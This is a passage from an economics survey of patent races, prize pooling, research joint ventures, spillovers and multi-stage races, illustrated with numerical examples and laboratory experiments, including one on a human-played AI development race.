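Collaborators may also be unable to tell who made the breakthrough, or may think it improper to ask, as mathematicians working together on a theorem might. Wu shows that they can then divide part of the reward according to how much effort each was making when the breakthrough came. This brings back the need to observe effort, but only at that moment.

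### When the firms are not alike

Wu's scheme can handle firms of different sizes by paying larger losers more. It does not work when some firms get more out of each unit of effort than others, because the firms should then give up at different times, and the bonus for winning can be right only for the most productive ones.

Das and Klein describe a similar result from a 2018 model by Wong, in which each firm has its own technology and one firm's technology starts with a higher chance of working. Reducing the winner's reward can raise the firms' joint profit, but no single split of the prize makes both kinds of firm behave as they would in a cartel. Either the firm with the lower chance quits too late or the firm with the higher chance quits too soon.

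In Das and Klein's own model, the winner gets a fraction of the prize and the rival gets the rest. With an equal split, the firms choose exactly as a cartel would, even if one is better at using the new method. This is consistent with the free-riding result because the firms in this model can only switch methods, not cut their research budgets, so neither can leave the cost of research to the other.

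A cartel's choices do not always lead to the fastest discovery. Das and Klein find that when the firms differ, the discovery comes soonest with a split between equal shares and winner-takes-all. If winning pays far more than losing, the weaker firm sticks with the new method too long. Its failures discourage the stronger firm, which then spends less time on the method it is better at. If winning pays only a little more, the weaker firm gives up the new method too soon.

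Firms may also know their own abilities better than their rivals do. Gandal and Scotchmer (1993), in *Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures*, show that a joint venture can still reach the research spending that maximises joint profit, without outside money and without making any member worse off for having joined, by letting payments depend on later evidence about each firm's ability. But if the firms can't observe one another's spending either, a venture that has to balance its own books may no longer be able to offer terms that every firm will accept, and the firms may have to settle for less than their joint optimum. Identical firms, by contrast, can use a simple pool without observing one another's spending.

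### Firms outside the agreement

An agreement that leaves out some competitors works much less well. Suppose three firms are racing for the $100 million and two of them agree to act as one, which they could do by pooling about 46 percent of the prize between themselves. Their combined success rate falls from 1.08 to 0.62. The outsider responds by raising its own rate from 0.54 to 0.62, so it does as much research as the two members together.

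If two of the three firms agree to share the prize, each member's expected profit rises only from $9.9 million to $10.7 million, while the outsider's rises to $21.4 million. Each firm would therefore prefer that the other two agree without it. The third firm gains nothing by joining them on equal terms, because each of the three would then expect $21.3 million. Its joining would be worth more than $10 million to each of the others, so they could afford to pay it to join. But if firms expect such payments, each has a reason to hold out for one.

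In a larger race, a small agreement can even hurt its own members. If two of four firms acted as one, each could expect $4.9 million instead of the $5.6 million it would get by racing. The two outsiders would gain more than the total gain for all four firms. Three of the four would have to agree for the members to benefit. Each member could then expect $7.1 million, and the last firm would again get $21.4 million. Firms that want to slow research would therefore recruit as many members as possible, which is the warning sign that Katz and Ordover suggest watching for.

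Outsiders do worse if the members share technology as well as the prize. *Bargaining over R&D Technology in Open Innovation* (Lee and Jindapon, 2024) studies a contest in which one firm has a better research technology and can license it to some or all of its competitors before the contest starts. A licensee pays a fixed fee upfront and gives up part of the prize if it wins. This second payment works like a pool from which only the technology's owner collects.

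The fixed fee does not change how much research anyone does, because a firm owes it whether it wins or loses. The share of the prize reduces research, because it makes winning less valuable to the licensees. When three firms compete for a $100 million prize and one has a technology that cuts the cost of research by a third, total research effort without licences is $50 million by Lee and Jindapon's formulas, valued at the advanced firm's costs. If both competitors get the technology for a fixed fee alone, they become stronger rivals and total effort rises to $67 million. If they must also give up half the prize when they win, it falls to $33 million. Too large a share makes licensees drop out of the contest, at least when there are outsiders to compete against.

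Lee and Jindapon find that the advanced firm always licenses its technology to at least one competitor. If there are no more than four firms, it licenses all its competitors. With five or more, the number of licenses depends partly on how good the technology is. If the technology is so good that firms without it would give up as soon as one competitor had it, the number depends on bargaining power. An advanced firm that can dictate the terms licenses all its competitors, but if it and its licensees bargain as equals, it licenses only one.

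In Lee and Jindapon's model, members of the coalition earn more than they would without it, and outsiders earn less. The opposite happens in the numerical race, where members only slow down, which makes the contest easier for the outsider. Members in Lee and Jindapon's model also gain a cheaper way to compete. A firm has more reason to join an agreement that gives its members better technology than one that only divides the prize.

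But their contest leaves out time. Somebody always wins the same prize, no matter how little research the firms do, so when they all do less, they save money as a group and lose nothing. A model of this kind can show that sharing the prize makes firms compete less intensely, but it can't show when sharing delays a discovery too much.

### New firms

Even an agreement that includes every firm in the race can fail if it attracts new ones. Suppose it costs $15 million to set up a laboratory before doing any research. Two firms that race can expect $21.4 million each, so each makes $6.4 million after paying for its laboratory. A third firm would expect only $9.9 million, so it would stay out.

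If the two firms then pool 80 percent of the prize, each can expect $32 million, or $17 million after the cost of the laboratory. But the slower race makes entry more attractive to other firms. If a newcomer enters and the original pair continues to act as one, the newcomer can expect $21.4 million, which easily covers the cost of its laboratory. The original firms are left with $10.7 million each, half what they were making before the agreement.

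The original firms might try to deter entry by announcing that they will end their agreement and race if anybody enters. A newcomer that believed them would expect $9.9 million and stay away. But it has little reason to believe them, because once it has entered, the original firms would also get only $9.9 million each by racing, compared with $10.7 million by keeping their agreement.

Letting newcomers into the pool does not solve the problem either. With 80 percent of the prize pooled, the firms' total expected profit before laboratory costs stays at $64 million regardless of how many firms join, so newcomers keep joining as long as an equal share covers the cost of a laboratory. Entry stops at four firms, each of which expects $16 million and keeps $1 million after paying for its laboratory. Together they make $4 million, whereas the two original firms made $12.8 million by racing. The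 discovery also takes two and a half years instead of ten months, and two of the four laboratories exist only because their owners wanted a place in the pool.

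## Research joint ventures and competition in the product market

Two firms that agree to share a prize could still spend years on the same failed experiment. A research joint venture can prevent that, but its partners usually keep competing in the product market. A discovery that both partners own may then earn them less combined than one that only the winner of a race owns.

### Three things a venture can do

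Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, distinguish between partners setting their research budgets together, running one laboratory, and sharing what they find. Partners can choose some of these without the others, although a single laboratory makes it hard to avoid sharing results.

A joint budget can stop partners from spending too much to beat each other or too little for fear of leaks, but it also makes it easy for them to cut research that customers would have wanted.

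Using one laboratory avoids duplicate work. If a laboratory's cost is proportional to its chance of success, the money that gives one laboratory a 40 percent chance would give two independent laboratories 20 percent each. The chance that at least one of them succeeds would be only 36 percent, because sometimes both would succeed. But von Graevenitz (2005), in *Integrating competition policy and innovation policy*, points out that two attempts can be better than one if research has diminishing returns. For example, if doubling a laboratory's chance of success quadruples its cost, two laboratories can reach a combined 40 percent chance for less than two thirds of what one would cost.

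When two partners in a research joint venture share results, both can use each finding. But each may leave the research to the other, as firms do when they pool the whole prize, and the partners may then compete away the profit from whatever they find.

### When joint budgets mean more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, study joint budgets on their own. Two firms make the same product. Each can do research to lower its production cost, and a share b of every cut spills over to its rival. The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce.

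For a numerical case, let the price be $100 minus the number of units sold, in millions. Each unit costs $40 to make at first, and a firm that wants to cut its own unit cost by x dollars must spend 2x² million dollars on research. If the firms' unit costs after research are A and B, firm A sells

(100 − 2A + B)/3 million units

and its profit in millions of dollars, before paying for research, is the square of that number.

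Firm A's own cost counts twice as much in this formula as its rival's. When B's research cuts B's cost by $1, A's cost falls by b dollars, which raises A's sales by 2b/3. But B's lower cost also makes it a stronger competitor, which lowers A's sales by 1/3. A's sales therefore change by (2b − 1)/3, so B's research helps A if b is more than one half and hurts A if b is less.

A firm that sets its own budget looks only at its own sales, which rise by (2 − b)/3 for each dollar it cuts. Partners who set budgets together add the effect on the other firm, which brings the total to (1 + b)/3. The cut that each firm pays for is then

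- with separate budgets, x = 60(2 − b)/[18 − (2 − b)(1 + b)]
- with joint budgets, x = 60(1 + b)/[18 − (1 + b)²]

The two are equal when b is one half. Above that, joint budgets lead to more research, and below it they lead to less:

| Spillover, b | Budgets | Cut each firm pays for | Total fall in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separate | $7.50 | $7.50 | $55.00 | 394 |
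| 0 | Joint | $3.53 | $3.53 | $57.65 | 424 |
| 0.6 | Separate | $5.33 | $8.53 | $54.31 | 465 |
| 0.6 | Joint | $6.22 | $9.95 | $53.37 | 466 |
| 1 | Separate | $3.75 | $7.50 | $55.00 | 478 |
| 1 | Joint | $8.57 | $17.14 | $48.57 | 514 |

With no spillovers, joint budgets reduce research by more than half. The partners gain about $60 million between them, and their customers lose about $116 million. With complete spillovers, joint budgets more than double research, and both the firms and their customers gain.

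When no research leaks between the firms and they set their own budgets, each earns $394 million, compared with $400 million if neither did any research. Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, show that firms in this model can face such a prisoner's dilemma only when spillovers are low, and never when they exceed 20 percent. In the numerical case, spillovers of 4 percent are enough to end it. Firms in the dilemma would like to agree to do no research at all, but such an agreement always hurts consumers. Amir and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should be less friendly to joint research budgets in industries with low spillovers.

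The partners might also agree on how much to produce. With complete spillovers, each would then pay for a cut of $10, a larger cut than under any arrangement in the table. But they would charge $60, more than customers would pay if the firms didn't cooperate at all, so a venture that does a lot of research is not necessarily good for customers. When spillovers are low, with b below about 0.41, firms that don't cooperate on anything do the most research, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) showed in an erratum, under the same title, correcting their original ranking.

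### Sharing results without sharing the bill

The firms have some control over how much of their research leaks. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect basic research to spill over more than the development of a specific product, but add that the contract between the firms also matters. Partners with an integrated laboratory can raise b to 1.

A 1992 model by Kamien, Muller and Zang compares four arrangements. Firms can do their research separately, set budgets together without sharing results, share results but set budgets separately, or set budgets together and share results.

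The table above can illustrate all four regimes. Suppose that 60 percent of each firm's cost reduction would leak to its rival anyway, and the firms agree to share the rest. If they keep separate budgets, each reduces its research from $5.33 to $3.75, because its work now helps its rival as much as itself. Sharing doesn't make up for the lost research, so unit costs fall by less than they would have without the agreement. The price is $55, the highest of the four. If the firms share results and set budgets together, the price is $48.57, the lowest of the four.

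Each firm earns $478 million if they share but keep separate budgets, compared with $465 million if they don't cooperate. So they might well sign an agreement that makes their customers worse off.

In this example, joint budgets without sharing lead to an even higher price than sharing alone if less than about 41 percent of each cut would leak anyway. Combining the two is best for both firms and customers, which agrees with the 1992 result as Kamien and Zang (1993) restate it in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*. They add that two competing ventures can do even better than one that includes the whole industry.

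A common kind of sharing agreement is a royalty-free cross-licence, in which each firm promises the others free use of whatever it discovers. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, finds that such an agreement lowers innovation however many firms join, even though it makes research more efficient. Silipo and Weiss find that it also lowers research effort when success is uncertain, unless all the discoveries would have leaked to rivals anyway.

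One solution is to share the costs as well. The study notes *Katz (1986)* (2016) describe Katz's model, in which firms first decide whether to join and then agree on how to divide costs and results. If n partners share everything and each pays 1/n of the total research bill, each will choose the amount of research that is best for all of them. In the numerical case, two partners who split the bill equally would each choose a cut of $8.57, the same as if they had set their budgets together.

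A cost-sharing rule can also discourage research. When no research leaks between firms, two partners can reach the low level of research they prefer by agreeing that each will pay the other a dollar for every dollar it spends on its own research. The payments cancel out because both firms spend the same amount, but research falls from $7.50 to $3.53. Such a clause would be hard to explain as anything other than an agreement to do less research.

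### How later competition erodes the prize

The conflict between sharing and profit is sharper when the firms are trying to invent a new product, since the only firm with the product is a monopolist. Choi's 1993 model, which Silipo and Weiss extend, includes the possibility of such a monopoly. Each of two firms may succeed or fail, and if both succeed, they compete.

For example, suppose each of two firms has a 40 percent chance of success. A firm that sells the product alone earns $100 million, and if both sell it, they earn $35 million each. If the firms keep their results to themselves, each can expect $29.6 million before paying for research. If they agree to share, both can sell the product when either succeeds, which happens 64 percent of the time, but each then earns only $35 million, so each can expect $22.4 million. The firms would turn the agreement down, even though it would make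 their customers four times as likely to have two sellers to choose from.

Sharing also weakens the incentive to make the discovery. A firm gains $74 million on average from succeeding if it keeps its results, but only $21 million if it has promised to share them, because 40 percent of the time its partner would have succeeded anyway. With a joint budget, the partners count the gain to both firms, which is $42 million, but this is still less than a firm gains by keeping its results.

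Choi found that firms may have no reason to cooperate unless spillovers are high, as Mukherjee (2023) explains in *Cooperative R&D for a New Product under Convex Production Costs*. A firm gives up less by agreeing to share a discovery if much of it would leak to the rival anyway.

The partners can also make sharing profitable by competing less. If they kept prices at the monopoly level and split the $100 million, each could expect $32 million from the agreement, compared with $29.6 million without one. In this example, any understanding that lets each partner earn more than about $46 million from a shared discovery makes the agreement worth signing. An authority that sees rivals eager to share a valuable product should therefore ask how they expect to make money from it.

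Katz and Ordover describe several ways a venture can soften competition. If each partner's contribution to the venture's costs rises with its sales, each sale costs the partner more, which pushes prices up. The partners might also produce the product jointly, or use their meetings to discuss prices. Katz and Ordover say the extra profit could restore some of the incentive to do research, but they consider this an inefficient way to restore it.

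In the most extreme case, two firms sell identical products and compete only on price. If they share a cost reduction, the price falls by the full amount and the firms gain nothing from their research. Developing a product together can bring firms closer to this situation by making their products more alike, as Bourreau and Dogan (2010) argue in *Cooperation in Product Development and Process R&D Between Competitors*.

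The problem disappears if the partners don't compete in the product market. Suppose the two firms sell in different countries and each can earn $100 million from the product whether or not the other has it. A success is worth $100 million to a firm working alone, but $120 million to partners who share results and set budgets together. Sharing results while setting budgets separately is still a mistake, because each firm would count only its own $60 million of that gain.

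Silipo and Weiss call spillovers *incremental* if wider use of a discovery raises the firms' total profit and *offsetting* if it lowers it. Firms have more reason to share when spillovers are incremental, which is more likely when their products complement each other or when they belong to different industries. Katz similarly concludes that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition between the partners' products is weak, results would leak anyway, the firms can share a lot of what they learn, and the research is basic.

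### What carries over to a race

Most of these models aren't about races. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, for instance, research always succeeds, no firm finishes first, and each firm keeps the benefit of its own cost reduction however much research its rival does. The threshold of one half depends on these assumptions and on a particular kind of competition between sellers, so it doesn't apply to a contest for a patent.

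Katz and Ordover apply the reasoning behind the threshold to a race in which both the winner and the loser may receive something. A firm's extra research lowers its rival's chance of winning but raises the chance that the rival will collect the loser's reward. Setting budgets jointly leads to more research only if the rival gains more from the second effect than it loses from the first.

In the made-up race for $100 million, suppose the two firms are working at their joint optimum. After discounting for delay, research that adds three percentage points to one firm's chance of winning takes two from its rival's. The rival therefore gains from this research only if losing pays more than two thirds as much as winning. The 80 percent pool pays the winner $60 million and the loser $40 million, which is exactly two thirds as much, so the rival neither gains nor loses.

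Spillovers can therefore do by accident what a pool does by contract. If imitation gave the loser more than $40 million of the $100 million, the firms would work too slowly for their own good, and joint budgets would speed them up. Firms can also learn from each other before anyone wins. Katz and Ordover cite a 1981 race model by Reinganum in which spillovers of this kind make cooperation more likely to raise research. (Grossman and Shapiro's staged venture also depends on sharing results partway through.)

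The conclusion about the public doesn't carry over to research races. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms always do less research than would be best for society, whether or not they cooperate. A venture that leads to more research therefore moves them in the right direction, but it would move them in the wrong direction in a race that is already too fast.

### A venture now or a licence later

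Firms may need a venture even if they could license a discovery afterwards, because waiting for a licence can be risky. Katz and Ordover imagine two firms in separate markets that could both use a discovery worth $30 million to each and costing $20 million to make. If both do the research, they spend $40 million in total and each keeps $10 million. If they did it once and split the cost, each would keep $20 million. But a firm that waits to buy a licence could face a price of $30 million, which would leave it with nothing. So without an agreement in advance, both firms do the research.

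Secrecy creates another problem for licensing. A buyer wants to see the discovery before paying for it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. Partners in a venture avoid this by paying in advance.

A single inventor who licenses a discovery may spread it more widely than a joint venture would. Katz and Ordover describe a model by Katz and Shapiro in which a licence may be worth less the more firms have one. When it is, adding a member to a venture never increases the number of firms that get the technology and may reduce it. Each new licensee takes business from the firms that already have the technology, and in a larger venture more of those losses fall on members.

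Von Graevenitz compares ventures and later licensing by how much social value is lost under each. Firms that expect to license later still have a reason to race, because each would rather sell the licence than buy it. They may therefore do too much research, while partners in a venture tend to do too little. When competition between their products is weak, licensing firms are more likely to do too much research, and the shortfall in a venture is smaller. Ventures therefore do better when product competition is weak and technological opportunities are good, and later licensing does better in the opposite conditions.

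The firms may not choose the arrangement that is best for the public. Mukherjee studies a new product whose production cost rises steeply with output, and suggests that the results may apply to vaccines. If one firm can't supply the whole market cheaply, two sellers can together earn more than a monopolist, so sharing the discovery is profitable even if no knowledge would leak. But the firms prefer to set research budgets together and share the discovery later through a licence, which can include a royalty on every unit sold. Customers and society may be better off if the firms promise at the start to share the discovery. Mukherjee suggests that governments may need taxes or subsidies to get firms to make that promise.

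### Money for untried approaches

Ventures can also change which approaches firms try. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2023), in *Research Joint Ventures*, study two firms that choose among many possible approaches, only one of which will work. Each firm has a limited budget and must pay interest to spend more.

Suppose there are ten equally promising approaches, each costing about $10 million, and two firms with $40 million each. If both fund the same four familiar approaches, they spend $80 million for a 40 percent chance of making the discovery. A venture could fund those four once and spend the remaining $40 million on four others, raising the chance to 80 percent. Or it could add only two, for a 60 percent chance, and save $20 million. In the second case, research spending falls but the discovery becomes more likely, so spending is a poor measure of what the venture has achieved.

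Whether the partners would spend their savings on new approaches depends on how strongly they compete. Brunner and colleagues call competition *soft* if a firm loses less by letting its rival have the innovation than it gains when both improve together. If competition is soft, a venture makes the discovery more likely even when money is plentiful. Otherwise, it does so only if borrowing is expensive enough, because the partners then have a reason to put their savings into approaches they would not have been willing to borrow for. The possibility of licensing makes these conditions harder to meet, because it already gives separate firms more reason to innovate.

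Prize-sharing can also encourage firms to try different methods. In the earlier example, two firms both choose a standard method with a 50 percent chance of working. Pooling more than a quarter of the $100 million prize would make it worthwhile for one of them to switch to the unusual method. But a pool can't give the firms more money to spend during the race.

Brunner and colleagues find that ventures which make a discovery more likely also benefit consumers, because both firms can use the result. Firms usually profit from such ventures unless competition is very intense. But they may also profit from a venture that makes the discovery less likely, because it saves them money. Firms' willingness to form a venture therefore does not by itself show that the venture will help innovation.

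Brunner and colleagues find many cases in which a merged firm would invest in the same approaches as a venture. In those cases, the savings from joint research don't justify a merger, because the discovery is equally likely either way and a venture keeps the two firms competing for customers.

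## Cooperation when a race has several stages

When a project has several stages, as most real projects do, one firm can pull ahead, which cannot happen in Loury's race. A lead changes how hard both firms work and what they could gain by cooperating.

### When a lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains when a firm that has fallen behind should give up. Suppose a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm working alone would make a profit, but two would both lose money if they continued until one succeeded. The firm that started first stays ahead as long as it keeps working, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. Both firms foresee this, so the late starter never enters, even if it would have been only a day behind and might have succeeded first by luck.

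A follower has a reason to compete if it can *leapfrog* its rival and become the new leader. This can happen when research has stages and the follower finishes one first by luck. It can also happen when firms learn about each other's work only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

For example, suppose a firm can advance one step a month for $5 million or two steps for $12 million, and the prize is $100 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader took only one step, the follower could spend $12 million to take two, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. So the leader sometimes has to take two steps to protect its lead. By the paper's formulas, it does so 76 percent of the time, and the follower gives up 86 percent of the time. A follower that is two or more steps behind always gives up.

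The sooner firms learn of a rival's progress, the smaller the lead that ends the race. Once the follower drops out, the leader works at the pace that costs it least, and there is no racing left to prevent. The waste comes earlier. In this model, firms that start level race hard until one is far enough ahead, and on average this uses up the winner's eventual profit.

### How effort changes during a two-stage race

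*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1985), the working paper that became their 1987 article, models a race in which two firms choose how hard to work at each point. Each must complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development, and the first to finish both takes the whole prize. The result of the first stage is worth nothing by itself, but a firm can't start the second stage without it. Each firm always knows which stage its rival has reached.

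The model has no general formula for the firms' speeds, but it is easy to solve for particular numbers. Suppose the prize is $100 million and the interest rate is 5 percent. Keeping a laboratory open costs $2 million a year, and a success rate of p costs another 40p² million, so a rate of 0.5 costs $12 million a year in total. The solution is:

| Position in the race | Success rate per year | Value of the position ($m) | Gain from completing the current stage ($m) |
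|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms in the first stage | 0.47 | 16.9 | 37.9 |
| Leader, in the second stage | 0.57 | 54.8 | 45.2 |
| Follower, still in the first stage | 0.33 | 4.0 | 26.7 |
| Both firms in the second stage | 0.87 | 30.6 | 69.4 |

A firm works harder the more it would gain from its next success. The leader is already in a good position, so finishing would add only $45 million. If the follower catches up, the leader's position becomes worth $24 million less, and both firms have much more to gain from winning. They are then in Lee and Wilde's single-stage race, and both work harder than at any earlier point.

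Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower and that effort is highest when both have finished the first stage. The pattern was similar in a laboratory experiment described in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, where players who were level worked hardest and followers worked least.

In theory, a firm that first takes the lead could speed up because it is closer to the prize, or relax because its rival may slow down or quit. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations the leader sped up unless the follower quit, and a follower that stayed in the race always slowed down. They also constructed an example in which both firms speed up.

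### A licence, an early patent or a venture

Besides licensing and a joint venture for the first stage only, Grossman and Shapiro consider a patent on the first-stage result, which would force the follower to stop.

In the example, once one firm is ahead, the two firms' positions are together worth $58.7 million. If the leader licenses its result, the firms become level and their positions are together worth $61.2 million, so a suitable fee makes both better off. The gain arises because the follower no longer has to repeat the leader's work. But a licence also guarantees that both firms will compete in the second stage, when research spending is highest. Without a licence, the leader has a 63 percent chance of finishing before the follower catches up.

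An intermediate patent avoids that contest. A leader with no rival has a position worth $70.3 million and can work at a rate of 0.37 instead of 0.57. But winning the first stage becomes more important, so both firms start faster, at 0.63 instead of 0.47. In some of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the extra early spending cost the firms more than the patent saved them later.

A first-stage venture removes the early rivalry. Each laboratory works at a rate of only 0.27, and neither repeats a stage that the other has completed. But, like a licence, the venture always leads to a second stage with two firms working at 0.87.

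Whether the venture is worthwhile can depend on the cost of running a laboratory. The table compares the original example with one in which keeping a laboratory open costs $8 million a year. In both, the firms are assumed to split the gain from a licence equally.

| Arrangement | Total profit, $2m laboratory ($m) | Average wait | Total profit, $8m laboratory ($m) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
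| Race | 33.8 | 29 months | 20.0 | 33 months |
| Licence after the first stage | 36.1 | 20 months | No licence | – |
| Intermediate patent | 40.4 | 42 months | 20.0 | 33 months |
| First-stage venture | 39.4 | 29 months | 16.4 | 20 months |

With the cheaper laboratories, the venture raises total profit by $5.6 million and hardly changes the wait. The first stage takes longer, but both firms are then ready to start the second.

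With the more expensive laboratories, the venture *lowers* total profit. Without it, a follower would have to spend about $36 million on average to finish the first stage and reach a position worth less than $27 million, so it quits and the leader finishes alone. The venture gives both firms the first result, which keeps both laboratories open and creates a contest that would not otherwise have happened. Grossman and Shapiro found the same thing in simulations with large fixed costs or small prizes, always in cases where the follower would have quit without a venture. Even in such cases, the venture can still be worthwhile because it saves the firms money in the first stage.

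The firms would turn down this venture even though it would bring the discovery more than a year sooner. If the discovery is worth more to society than about 1.8 times the prize, society loses when they refuse. With the cheaper laboratories, the firms prefer the venture to a licence, but a licence is better for society if the discovery is worth more than about twice the prize.

Whenever firms would agree to a licence, a joint venture would be better for the firms themselves. Both arrangements share the first result, but only the venture also coordinates the work that leads to it. This comparison leaves out the cost of running a venture and the chance that partners will try fewer approaches, and it assumes that the venture doesn't reduce the prize.

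Partners may also hide their results. In the example with cheaper laboratories, a firm that has just finished the first stage has a position worth $55 million if it alone has the result, but $31 million after sharing it. A venture with two separate laboratories therefore needs a way to check that each partner reports its successes. A rival can learn from a firm's success even if the firm keeps the technical details secret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is, so one firm's success encourages its rival by showing that the stage is easier than the rival feared.

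### Why rivals stop sharing as the product nears

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the race ends when one firm wins, but often the loser can finish later and compete for customers. Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, ask at which stages such firms would share their results. All the steps in their model are equally difficult, and no knowledge leaks between the firms. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to license a step to the other for a fee. The firms agree if sharing raises their combined profit.

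Suppose a project has two steps. A firm that sells the product alone earns $20 million a year, two sellers earn $8 million each, and research costs each firm $3 million a year. One firm has finished both steps and the other has finished only the first. If they don't share, they make $17 million a year between them until the second firm finishes, which is the monopolist's $20 million minus the follower's research costs. Sharing would bring them only $16 million a year, so they don't share.

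Suppose one firm has finished the first step and the other has not. If both work at the same rate, the leader has a 75 percent chance of finishing first, and sharing reduces this to 50 percent. But sharing saves the follower's research costs and will probably bring one of the firms to market sooner. Under Erkal and Minehart's formula, with a success rate of 0.5 a year and an interest rate of 10 percent, the firms will share the first step unless a monopoly is worth more than about $35 million a year.

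A lead is worth less early in a race because the follower has more chances to overtake. In a project with ten steps, a firm that has finished one step while its rival has finished none has only a 59 percent chance of finishing first. A firm that has completed the project can't be overtaken, so sharing means giving up its monopoly.

If two sellers earned $9 million each instead of $8 million, the firms would share the last step, because their combined $18 million would be more than $17 million. They would then share the first step too, because neither could expect a monopoly worth protecting. Erkal and Minehart find that when followers never quit, firms that share a later step also share the earlier one. They prove this for projects with two or three steps, and their calculations suggest it holds for longer ones.

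The order can reverse, so that firms share a later step but not the first, if competition between sellers is so strong that a follower may quit. The firms may refuse to share the first step because, if the leader also completes the second, the follower will leave and the leader will have the market to itself. If the follower catches up instead, they may share the next step. The order can also reverse when one firm is much worse at the second step than at the first. Sharing the first step would lead that firm to start expensive work that the leader might soon make unnecessary.

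Erkal and Minehart assume that each laboratory works at a fixed speed, so sharing can't start the kind of spending contest that makes a venture unprofitable in Grossman and Shapiro's model. This makes early sharing look more attractive than it would if firms could speed up in response.

Erkal and Minehart cite two studies that fit the usual pattern. Oxley and Sampson found that direct competitors in electronics and telecommunications equipment tended to keep joint manufacturing and marketing out of their research alliances. Lerner and Merges found that biotechnology companies formed most of their alliances before animal studies began. Neither finding shows that a fear of losing a monopoly is the cause. Early research may also leak more easily, which gives firms another reason to share it.

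In a 2005 model, firms can form and break up joint ventures during the race. Firms that start level cooperate at first, but separate before the last stage if they expect to compete seriously for customers. If they can collude in the product market, they stay together and make the discovery jointly. A firm that is one step behind usually can't get its rival to cooperate, except when the race would lose money and cooperation would save a lot. Firms that are more than one step apart never cooperate. In an experiment with 86 races, players broadly behaved as the model predicts, although less consistently.

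In the 2005 model, cooperating firms also move slowly towards the discovery. If rivals plan to cooperate until the product is ready, customers may therefore wait longer for it and then pay more.

### Which stages an agreement must cover

Firms can gain the most from an agreement by signing it while they are level. In the two-stage example with cheaper laboratories, they could make at most $52.1 million by cooperating from the start, compared with $33.8 million from racing. Once one firm is ahead, full cooperation would still add about $16 million to their total profit, but the leader would insist on keeping at least $55 million of the $75 million their positions would then be worth. With the more expensive laboratories, the follower is about to quit anyway, and cooperation would add less than $3 million.

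With the cheaper laboratories, a venture that covers only the first stage achieves less than a third of the possible gain, because most of the waste comes in the second stage. The firms could get the rest by also agreeing at the start to pool 75 percent of the prize. Each laboratory would then work at a rate of 0.31 in the second stage instead of 0.87. With the more expensive laboratories, a 61 percent pool would raise the venture's total profit from $16.4 million to $23.9 million, which is more than the firms would make by racing. A venture that looks unprofitable may therefore need only an agreement about the final stage.

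The pool doesn't work well without the venture. If the firms with cheaper laboratories pooled 75 percent of the prize but did their first-stage research separately, each would want the other to do the work. A firm that did all the research could expect $16 million, while its idle partner could expect $27 million. In a one-stage race, the right pool makes it worthwhile for both firms to work, but in this race an idle firm also avoids the cost of keeping a laboratory open through two stages.

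Customers have less reason to want cooperation to extend to the final stage. Adding the 75 percent pool to the venture lengthens the average wait for the discovery from 29 months to 40. If the discovery is worth more than about 4.3 times the prize to society, the public loses more from the delay than the firms save, and society would be better off if the firms shared the early research and then raced.

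## Evidence from experiments and from real joint ventures

In the racing models, a firm knows exactly what a lead is worth and when to give up, but real competitors may not. Outsiders can rarely see what a company expects to earn from a discovery. In a laboratory, experimenters set the prize and the costs, so they can check whether people race as hard as the theory predicts.

### Races in the laboratory

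In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie had 94 participants play 470 races in pairs. The first player to collect 16 points won a prize of 20 units of experimental money, and players who finished together split it. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players bought something, each got an extra point, much as rival firms learn from each other's research.

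Speed has no value in this game, because the prize is the same after six rounds as after sixteen. A pair starting from zero can win it most cheaply if one player buys a point each round, which costs 3.2 units in total. But in theory, two players who are level will both buy two points every round and spend 9.6 units between them. Once one player is at least two points ahead, the other should give up, and the leader can finish cheaply.

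Tied players bought about 1.7 points a round on average, a little less than predicted. Players two points behind should have bought nothing, but they did so only 21 percent of the time and bought two points 61 percent of the time. Players two points ahead bought two points 73 percent of the time, although one would have been enough if the follower had given up. Most followers stopped buying only when at least four points behind.

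The table shows how much of their best possible joint earnings the pairs lost. In the short races, players started with at least eight points.

| Start of the race | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Level, long race | 38% | 27% |
| Level, short race | 17% | 14% |
| Two points apart, long race | 0% | 20% |
| Two points apart, short race | 0% | 10% |
| Four points apart, long race | 0% | 14% |
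| Four points apart, short race | 0% | 6% |

Pairs that started level wasted less than predicted, which Kassab and Xie attribute to races in which one player pulled ahead. Pairs that started unequal wasted more than predicted, because followers kept trying to catch up. An agreement between these unequal players would still have saved them money in the laboratory after one had a clear lead, although in theory it would save nothing at that point.

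The players came closer to the theory's predictions with practice, so experienced firms might waste less, but a firm may get only one chance at a major discovery. Other experiments show a less clear link between a player's position in the race and effort. Kassab and Xie cite a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which progress was uncertain and leaders did not invest more than followers.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

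Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

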